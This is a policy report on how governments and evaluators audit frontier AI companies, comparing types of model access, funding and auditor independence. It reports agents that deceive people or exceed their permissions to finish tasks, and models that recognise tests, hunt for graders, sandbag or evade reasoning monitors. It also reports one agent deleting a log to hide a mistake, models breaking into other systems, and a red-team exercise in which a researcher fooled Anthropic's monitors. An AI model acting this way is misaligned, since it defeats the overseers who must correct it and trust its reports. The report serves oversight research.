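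How dangerous a model is depends partly on how the company runs it. A model that has the passwords to a training cluster is more dangerous than the same model in a sealed sandbox. In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all got into other organisations' systems. Charnock and colleagues recount that the models at Anthropic and Meta reached the internet because the companies had made mistakes in setting up the tests. An outside test could have revealed that these models were good at hacking, and perhaps that they were willing to do it, but it could not have revealed the open internet connections at Anthropic and Meta.

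| What the assessor wants to know | Main evidence | Access needed | Could the assessor work remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model help with weapons or hacking? | Answers and actions of a helpful-only version | Generous black-box | Yes |
| Does the model hide abilities or behave better under test? | Written reasoning, internal activity, effects of further training | Grey-box or white-box | Yes, through a secure interface |
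| Did training reward deception or cheating? | Checkpoints, training tasks and rewards | Training records, plus the models | Mostly, if the company will release the records |
| Would staff notice an agent misbehaving? | Live monitors, permissions and alerts | Internal systems and staff | Partly, with an account like a remote employee's |
| How much is AI speeding up research? | Scores of unreleased models, internal metrics, interviews | Confidential data and staff | Yes, if the company agrees |

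### The 2024 case against black-box audits

In January 2024, most outside testers had access only to a model's inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published that month by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, argued that such testers see a tiny sample of what a model might do and learn little about why it does it. They may be unable to tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter around it, and they can give the developer little help fixing problems.

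White-box access allows stronger methods. A tester can calculate how each small change to a prompt would move the model towards a forbidden answer, and try the most promising ones instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" information, such as code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

Suppose a model deliberately does badly on biology questions. A tester with black-box access can reword the questions or give the model reasons to try harder, but may never find a prompt that works. A tester with grey-box access can also train the model on a few correct answers. If its score then jumps on different biology questions, it could probably have answered them all along, because a few examples could not have taught it so much. A tester with white-box access can also compare the model's internal activity on these questions with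 its activity on questions it answers as well as it can. None of these methods is certain to work, but those that need more access depend less on the model's cooperation.

Some of the access that Casper and colleagues wanted is no longer unusual. AISI and CAISI have worked with helpful-only models and live classifier scores, and several companies have let METR read their models' raw reasoning. Frontier models now write out many intermediate steps before they answer a hard question. A tester who can read those steps can learn part of why a model gave its answer, which once seemed to require examining the network's internals.

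But developers have also begun to use large numbers of agents in their own research, which creates risks that auditors can learn little about from access to the weights. For these risks, what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" information matters more than access to the model itself.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It strengthens Casper and colleagues' argument, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can pass every black-box test of its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, describes models that searched for the grading program during a test and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Awareness rates were 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for later experimental models trained with reinforcement learning.

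Those figures are a year old, and newer models seem to recognise tests more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course. That is a guess, but testers can't rule it out just because they see no signs of awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning or answer.

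Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. A clean result from a model that recognises the test is therefore likely to make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its safety case that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

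A model can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. In a September 2026 assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that models told they were in a simulation discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness is a reason to give outside evaluators white-box access. A tester could then look for the internal activity that occurs when a model recognizes a test, suppress it and run the test again. Testers might be able to do this remotely if the interface allowed it.

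Records of real work offer another way around the problem. They can include misbehaviour that occurred without an invented scenario, such as an agent deleting a log to hide its mistake in a company's own code. But real work includes few opportunities to cause a catastrophe, so good behaviour there doesn't prove that a model would behave well if the stakes were much higher.

### The *Frontier Risk Report*

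METR relied on such records in the *Frontier Risk Report*, an assessment that falls between an ordinary outside test and a permanent presence inside a company. It covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. The four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their internal models and to private information on how fast their capabilities were growing.

METR wanted to know whether a company's agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

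To study the agents' means, or capabilities, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. One challenge was to hack METR's infrastructure. In a benchmark called MirrorCode, agents had to rebuild complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code, and they completed some tasks that would take a person weeks. Overall, the agents did best on tasks where progress was easy to check and were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions.

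METR's evidence about agents' motives came mainly from incidents in system cards, incidents that companies reported privately, and cheating it saw in its own tests. It gave little weight to benchmarks of bad behaviour or to artificial demonstrations. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

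Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards. The models' architecture prevented them from reasoning at length without writing it down, so monitors that read the reasoning had a good chance of catching a complicated plot. METR checked this limit by testing models on four benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable.

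In the embedded test at Anthropic, the METR researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the monitors. An outside tester could have learned that models need to reason in writing, but not how easily someone could disable Anthropic's monitors.

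METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected those limits to weaken within months. The Hugging Face break-in, about two months after the report, fitted its account of agents that break rules to succeed at a task, though it was not a rogue deployment in METR's sense.

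The companies could not veto METR's public report, but each decided which of its own non-public information METR could publish. They saw a near-final draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR also wrote each company a private report.

Companies could also influence what the public saw in other ways. A company could withdraw without anyone being told, any time before approving the use of its information. It could also have METR remove details or make them anonymous. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and says it needed a fairly strong reason to contest one. Readers can therefore trust the overall conclusions more than the completeness of the evidence.

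### What the unpublished evidence changed

METR's later work on Anthropic gives a better idea of how much confidential evidence matters. The August *Risk Report* argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It also argues that even if a model did misbehave, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers. An outside tester could examine the claim about capabilities, but the other claims rest partly on how Anthropic trains its models and monitors their internal use.

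In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but made no redactions.

Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

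The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They did not have to visit the company or test a model to reach this view.

Anthropic's reports also cover the risk from AI that automates research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the February report using documents, and said in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access for the August report. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

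This time METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews are hard to compare directly because both the models and the reports had changed. Still, in May METR could say only that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, while with the internal data it could judge the risk itself.

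Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low. Brinsa writes that it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been literally true, but "about two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR judged the public report to have understated the acceleration overall.

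METR also made its own estimate of a related quantity, how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Most of the team thought that by October the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A combined index of benchmarks gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the tasks were, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

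Even with unusually good access, METR could not precisely measure how much AI R&D had accelerated at Anthropic, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

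### How far better remote access could go

Much of the evidence in these reviews consisted of documents, data and interviews, which a company can provide remotely. This supports the case for improving remote access rather than placing auditors in company offices. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outside evaluators need more than black-box access, and examine how evaluators could study a model's internals remotely without exposing the developer's data or the evaluators' own. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, also treat secrecy as a problem for both sides.

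Evaluators could do white-box testing remotely by writing code that measures or changes the model's internal activity and having the developer run it on its own computers. The evaluator would receive the measurements but never the weights. The developer would have to limit how much data it returns, because enough internal data could help someone copy the model, but tight limits would make it harder for the evaluator to follow up a surprising result.

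If a company sent an evaluator its full risk report and the raw incident records behind it, the evaluator could also catch selective reporting of the kind that METR noticed.

Even if a company shares all its documents, they won't describe weaknesses its staff haven't noticed. For example, only an attack on the live system revealed the holes in Anthropic's monitoring.

A remote tester could attack a copy of the system in a testbed. Copying a finished model is fairly easy, since the host can load the same weights and filters that customers use, but copying a place where people and agents work is much harder. AISI's simulated company network, for example, had no defenders. A copy of a developer's internal agent system would need the same tools, permissions, passwords and monitors as the original, and constant updates.

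An evaluator could check such a copy by replaying randomly chosen past agent sessions in the testbed and comparing the alerts with those the live system produced at the time. If the live monitor flagged a session and the copy did not, the copy is missing something. This would work only if the company's records were complete, which OpenAI's were not after the Hugging Face break-in. The comparison also doesn't test the staff, who may respond quickly to an alert on Monday morning but miss the same alert on Saturday night. To test them, an evaluator would have to stage harmless misbehaviour in the live system and time the response.

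In an unrealistic testbed, invented names, empty inboxes and a network with no other activity may also help a model recognise the test. Making the copy more realistic should reduce that problem, but it may mean using real company data, which raises the concern about secrets again.

A company may accept these shortcomings because it fears that an auditor in its offices would learn its trade secrets. But Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker may steal a remote tester's access keys, which can remain valid for months. The attacker might then copy the model's weights, turn off its safety controls or insert a backdoor (a hidden way to make it misbehave).

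Remote access is safer when the evaluator needs only a model's answers, and a secure room is safer for the weights and the most sensitive training records. An on-site auditor's movements can also be restricted. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, may visit only agreed points within a declared site, and the country's officials may accompany them.

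### Does it matter where the auditor sits?

Comparisons of outside testers with embedded auditors usually combine two differences, because the embedded auditor works inside the company and also has rights that the outsider lacks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an embedded evaluator could in theory work remotely, with the same access as a remote employee, and that much of the value they expect depends on deeper access.

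The record so far suggests that access rights matter more than working on site. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not query the main model even from inside OpenAI's offices. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic used scores, metrics and interviews, none of which requires being on site. The most useful thing about METR's three weeks at Anthropic was permission to attack the live monitoring system, which the company could also have given to someone working elsewhere on a company laptop.

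Location still has some effect on what an auditor can find. Companies may grant more access to someone they can supervise, so an auditor may have to work in the office to see the most sensitive systems. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may also tell an auditor on site about worries they have not raised with their managers. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them, and escorts like those at OpenAI would reduce them.

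A government would gain more from a legal right to query internal models, read training records, test live safeguards and interview staff than from a rule about where auditors work.

### An experiment to separate location from access

The 2026 assessments can't settle how much location adds, because the company, the system and the access changed from one assessment to the next. A better test would have three teams of similar skill examine the same internal system over the same weeks, without talking to each other:

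- an outside team with an API and the company's documents
- a remote team with an employee-like account, white-box tools and video calls with staff
- an on-site team with exactly the same rights as the remote team

Each team would have the same number of people and days, and the same computing power. Beforehand, a few of the company's engineers would plant some harmless faults and tell nobody else. They might make a monitor skip one kind of agent traffic, add a training task that rewards cheating, or give a group of agents more permissions than the written policy allows. The teams would also look for real faults. Independent judges would read the reports without knowing which team wrote which. They would count the planted faults each team found, rate the seriousness of the real faults and note false alarms.

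Comparing the outside team with the remote team would show how much access rights help, and comparing the remote team with the on-site team would show how much working inside the company adds. If the remote and on-site teams did about equally well, a government could write access rights into law and let companies and auditors decide where the auditors work. If the on-site team found many more real faults, especially ones nobody had thought to look for, the case for resident auditors would be much stronger.

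One trial would not be enough, because a single very skilled tester could decide the result. Several companies would have to repeat it with the teams swapping places. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, which tend to come from assumptions that everyone in the company shares.

METR or another evaluator could try a version that takes less work during its next assessment. Its staff would write down their estimate of the risk after reading the public report, after reading the private one, after remote tests, and after a period on site, noting each time what had changed their minds. The only extra work would be keeping this record, but the order of the steps would affect the results because each step builds on the one before.

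## Who has the expertise, and who pays

A legal right to examine a company's models is of little use to a government with nobody able to do the examining. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that it is hard to recruit people into government, and especially model testers, because they could easily earn more elsewhere, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If governments can't solve this problem, they will have to rely on private evaluators, however much access the law gives public ones. Britain's experience suggests that money and good management can solve much of it.

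### The people each option needs

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares audits in nine fields, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software, and identifies the kinds of people AI audits would need. Machine-learning engineers can run standard benchmarks, which are largely automatic, but red-teaming also requires specialists in the danger being tested. Security professionals can check how well a company guards its models, and auditors with compliance experience can check whether it follows its own procedures.

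Governments and private firms can both hire compliance auditors and security professionals from other industries. Red teams are harder to assemble, partly because some members need security clearance. Stein and his co-authors estimate that examining a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors.

They also expect that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of public staff if it did the most critical work itself. They reached this figure by scaling the staff of other US regulators to the size of the American AI industry, which then had revenue of about $25 billion. They call it a rough first estimate, and staffing needs may not rise in proportion to revenue, because a company that doubles its revenue doesn't necessarily have twice as many models to test.

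A government that leaves most audits to private firms needs fewer specialists and can employ more generalists, because its main job is to supervise the auditors. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products itself, more than 70% of auditing team members are technical specialists.

CAISI's hiring plans suit a body that tests models itself. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests 34 new posts, including five AI research scientists, five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. Only two posts are for physical scientists, and none is for an auditor. CAISI would still have to borrow most of its weapons expertise from other agencies, and it would need to hire different people to inspect how a company is run.

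### Does AISI really have six times the money?

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. AISI gives its budget as £66 million a year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISI had about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that it is spreading over two years. On these figures, AISI's budget was 5.9 times CAISI's.

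The ratio of AISI's funding to CAISI's depends on which figures are used. DSIT, the British department responsible for AISI, plans to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. The lower figure is about $81 million, eight times what CAISI gets from Congress. This is consistent with the one-eighth in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

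Neither ratio includes all the resources the two bodies can use. CAISI borrows experts and equipment from other agencies, whose budgets pay for them. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, far more than its own budget could buy.

The funding gap between AISI and CAISI may soon widen. The British government has promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists the money among the measures in October's Budget. Neither gives a timetable. If the government spread the money evenly over the three years from April 2027, AISI would have a total of £100 million a year, or about $134 million. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI.

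The staffing claim is harder to check because NIST's submission gives no separate headcount for CAISI, only a total of 93 posts in 2026 for all of NIST's AI work. A rough estimate is possible from the requested increase of $16.05 million for the 34 new posts, which is about $472,000 each, including equipment and contracts. At that rate, $15 million would support about 32 posts. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, plus people in policy and operations, so "more than three times" is plausible.

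| Organisation | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan | About 32 posts, estimated from NIST's costs |
| AISI | £60 million planned for 2026/27 (about $81 million), before the October increase | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 | Fewer than 50 full-time |
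| Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator | $40 million funding round in August 2026 | About 30 |

The figures for METR and Vals AI, from CNBC (2026), are pledges and investments that may have to last several years, so they cannot be compared directly with annual budgets. Staff numbers give a better comparison. METR has had to split fewer than 50 people between its own research and work on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Britain's public institute has more than twice as many technical staff as METR has employees. Neither the best-known private evaluator in the United States nor its public counterpart is large, though the private one is larger.

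### Can a government compete for talent?

The highest salary among the new CAISI posts is $169,279, for senior scientists and hacking specialists. In 2024, METR, a non-profit, offered $275,000 to $315,000 for a *Head of People* to run its recruitment and staffing. A senior government scientist would earn little more than 60% of the lowest salary METR offered for that non-technical post. AI companies, which can also offer shares, are even harder for the government to match.

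Even so, AISI has grown from just over 30 technical staff to more than 100. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

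AISI's researchers can examine unreleased models from competing companies, use a great deal of computing power and give advice that reaches the prime minister's office, all of which are hard to do elsewhere. The government set AISI up to work like a start-up so that researchers would not have to wait for the usual official procedures. People who value these things may accept a lower salary for a few years.

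CAISI has also attracted excellent people. According to Transformer, CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, and its technical staff are reputed to be among the strongest in Washington. But CAISI's small size may limit what it can find. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. This is weak evidence at best, because CAISI may have reported others privately.

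AISI's record shows that governments can hire good AI researchers. It is weaker evidence that they can hire several hundred, or keep them. AISI may have recruited the people most willing to accept a pay cut, and the next hundred could be harder to persuade. Inspector jobs inside companies would also lack some of AISI's appeal, because inspectors would spend less time on research and more on logs, permissions and interviews.

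Kratsios suggests "tours of duty", in which specialists join the government for a limited time. This would suit researchers who don't want to leave industry for good, and they would bring recent knowledge of how the companies work. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* already invites outside experts to become guest researchers or permanent employees. Short tours make it harder to build up experience of any one company, and they are less useful for secret work, because a researcher who comes for a year may spend much of it waiting for a clearance. Stein and colleagues propose keeping a pool of accredited experts in universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance, so an agency can call on them when several new models arrive at once.

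A government could also avoid civil service pay limits by sponsoring a separate institution. The Federation of American Scientists paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre for the Commerce Department. In such a centre, a private organisation runs a laboratory for the government under a long-term contract and can set its own salaries because the staff are not public employees. Most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories work this way.

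Good researchers also want to know that their employer will exist in two years. CAISI has lost staff and two directors this year and has no permanent head. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would establish CAISI in law, which should make it harder for an administration to close. AISI has faced uncertainty too, since Computer Weekly reported in July that Britain's incoming government planned to abolish DSIT. But AISI had a published budget running to 2030, and three months later it was promised more money. Such security probably helps recruitment, though nobody has measured how much.

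### Where the money can come from

**Annual appropriations.** Congress funds CAISI from general taxation, one year at a time. This keeps CAISI financially independent of AI companies, but its budget depends on politics and adjusts slowly. CAISI received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, while the models it tests became far more capable. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including the software company Workday, urged Congress at least to maintain the funding, so critics of the industry are not the only ones who want a larger CAISI.

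Legislators have had trouble agreeing on a larger amount. The draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million for CAISI, and its co-author Jay Obernolte has said CAISI needs close to that much every year. The AI Security and Innovation Act provides only $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer adds that House rules kept the committee from going above $20 million. Even if a bill authorised more, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately, and it could appropriate less.

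The White House has requested $27 million for CAISI, and NIST estimates that the extra money would let CAISI publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 instead of four. But the same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, including $20.4 million from its work on biotechnology, which is more than CAISI would gain. The biotechnology cut could remove the kind of expertise that testers partly depend on to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Britain, by contrast, has set out AISI's funding four years ahead, which makes it easier to sign long contracts and offer secure jobs, though a later government could still change the plan.

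**Fees on the companies.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, although Congress still decides how much it may spend. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges the national banks it supervises and needs no annual appropriation. An AI regulator could use either approach and base its fees on developers' revenue or the computing power they use for training. The companies that create the need for oversight would then pay for it, and the budget could grow with the industry.

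Fees work best when many companies pay them. A bank regulator can lose one bank without much effect on its budget, but an AI regulator might get most of its income from five or six developers. If two of them merged or one moved its training abroad, the regulator might have to lay off staff. A reserve fund would help, and so would a law that fixes the total fees and divides them among whichever companies remain. The developers could afford the fees. Six developers sharing a $100 million budget equally would pay about $17 million each, while Anthropic alone expects to spend at least $200 million a year on its partnership with Accenture.

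**Philanthropic grants.** Donations allow METR to work without payment from the companies it evaluates. Donors can act quickly. In six months of 2026, they committed about five times the $13.6 million in contributions that METR received in all of 2024. Grants also let a non-profit study a risk before any government or customer is willing to pay for the work. This makes philanthropy a good way to develop new tests. But donors fund what interests them and can lose interest, so it is a poor way to pay for an inspection that the law requires every year.

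**Payment by developers.** Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Illinois will require large developers to hire their own auditors from 2028. Because each company pays for its own audit, this approach costs taxpayers little and can expand quickly, but it may also encourage lenient audits. Anthropic thinks that embedded evaluation should eventually rely on pooled or government money. In a pooled system, every developer would pay into one fund, and an independent body would choose and pay each company's auditor.

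**Free computing and model access.** OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to HM Treasury. The credits could be worth twice the £100 million that the government is putting into the laboratory. METR has also received computing and model access from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to idvorkin-ai-tools' *METR*, a profile on a personal website.

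These gifts matter because good tests use a lot of computing power. In July 2026, AISI warned that lower-budget tests could lead officials to underestimate what models can do in cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A public supercomputer only partly solves this, because testers can't run a closed model on it unless the developer shares the weights. They usually have to use the developer's servers, so they need either money for queries or free access.

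A company that provides credits voluntarily can reduce them or refuse to renew them, perhaps just as a test starts to produce interesting results. A government could instead require developers to supply enough free computing for any official test. This would cost the company about the same, but the tester would not depend on its goodwill. The law would need to set a limit, since testers who pay nothing for queries have little reason to economise.

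### What three arrangements would cost

A government that wants to oversee six frontier developers could put a permanent team inside each company, build a central testing institute, or accredit private auditors and let the companies hire them. NIST's request is a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of each post. NIST expects the new posts to be vacant for a quarter of the first year on average. If all 34 people worked the full year and the other costs stayed the same, the total would be about $17.7 million, or $520,000 per person. Roughly $200,000 of the per-person figure is salary and benefits, and the rest is for equipment, outside services, research contracts and other costs.

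The estimate for the embedded option is based on an assumed team of 12 at each company: five machine-learning researchers, three security engineers, two auditors, a specialist in weapons risks and a team leader. That is twice as many people as Apollo is sending to OpenAI. Another 18 people at headquarters would compare findings across companies, handle legal and security questions, and replace inspectors who are away or changing companies. The total is 90 posts, costing about $47 million a year.

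If the central institute had 100 technical staff and 50 people in policy, security and operations, these 150 posts would cost $78 million. That is close to AISI's planned budget of about $81 million, although AISI also spends some of its money on grants.

Accreditation needs fewer people. If 25 officials wrote standards, examined applicants and reviewed reports, they would cost $13 million, and having a second team repeat one deep audit would add $5 million a year. The companies would pay for the original audits. An audit at the high-assurance level that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million each, six would cost $30 million.

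The government might have to pay more to fill these posts. Doubling pay and benefits would add about $200,000 per person and bring the average salary to around $290,000, within the range that METR advertised in 2024.

| Arrangement | Public posts | Public cost per year | Public cost with doubled pay | Main costs to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent teams in six companies | 90 | $47 million | $65 million | Office space and staff time |
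| Central testing institute | 150 | $78 million | $108 million | Model access and staff time |
| Accreditation of private auditors | 25 | $18 million | $23 million | $30 million for audits, plus staff time |

Accreditation costs the public far less than the other options, but its total cost of $48 million is almost the same as that of the embedded teams. Taxpayers save mostly because the companies pay instead. A government could also make the companies pay without using private auditors, by charging them a fee for public inspectors.

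The $20 million a year in the AI Security and Innovation Act would barely cover the accreditation scheme, leaving little or nothing for CAISI to test models. The $100 million in the earlier draft could pay for the central institute and accreditation at NIST's salaries, or for the embedded teams and accreditation even with doubled pay. All three arrangements together would need 265 posts and about $143 million a year, or $196 million with doubled pay. That staffing is in line with the hundreds of people Stein and colleagues expected.

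Computing costs could change these totals more than salaries do. Using AI agents to analyse the records of the Hugging Face break-in cost about $400,000. If each of the six embedded teams did one analysis of that size a month, the yearly cost would rise by $29 million, to about $76 million. AI agents may become cheaper, but the companies' own agents will probably produce more records to examine.

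The supply of auditors could limit oversight more than the budget does. California recently passed two laws on independent verification, one of which creates a state register of AI auditors, CNBC reports. A register helps companies find qualified auditors, but it doesn't train any. If six companies each needed ten private auditors all year, they would need 60, more than METR's entire full-time staff. Public inspectors would come from much the same pool, so a government that hired quickly could leave private evaluators short of staff. Paid training posts for security engineers and auditors from other industries would take longer to produce results but would increase the number of people available to both government and private evaluators.

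## Do payment and closeness bias the assessor?

The fewer people who can audit an AI company, the harder it is to find one with no ties to it. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that checks complex systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths with those they assess. An outside auditor may also need the developer's money, and an auditor who works at the company may start to see things as its staff do. AI audits are too new to show how much either problem distorts the results, so the best evidence comes from factories, banks, nuclear plants and aircraft.

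### A trial with factory auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an environmental audit every year. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor, who measures its pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees, while factories paid only about 24,000 on average for an audit, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

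Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their trial covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
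- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the rules and not just from a better choice of auditors.

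The factories under the new rules then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visit, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in factories under the old system. The fall came mainly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system also account for part of the average difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

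Because the changes came as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. There is weaker evidence about two of them, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. The pollution that auditors reported had been falling, but it jumped when the bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at factories still in the old system, perhaps because they thought someone might check there too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If a central pool pays the auditor but the factory still chooses who it is, the factory can look for a lenient one. Random assignment won't help much either if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

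The same team also tried more government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), their report for a body that funds studies of development projects, describes how they hired retired staff of the regulator to double inspections at some factories, from about two to four a year. These public inspectors, who had no client to please, cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from any penalty.

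### From 473 factories to six developers

Illinois will have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat, because developers will choose and pay their own auditors from 2028. But AI has far fewer companies and auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

| | Gujarat trial | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies under audit | 473 factories | About six large US developers |
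| Auditors | 42 firms in the first year | A few dozen organisations, few with experience of deep audits |
| What they measure | Set pollutants, against legal limits | Models' behaviour and companies' safeguards, with few agreed limits |
| Can a second team repeat the work? | Yes, by the same method | Yes for a saved checkpoint, but less easily for interviews or live monitoring |
| What follows a bad report | Fines, closure or loss of water and power | In the United States, mostly whatever the company decides |

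Back-checks should work well for tests of a model. A factory's emissions can change between two visits, but a saved checkpoint stays the same, so a second team can repeat the test on an identical model. A judgement, such as whether a company's staff would notice a misbehaving agent, is harder to check because two honest auditors might disagree and the company may have changed its monitoring between their visits.

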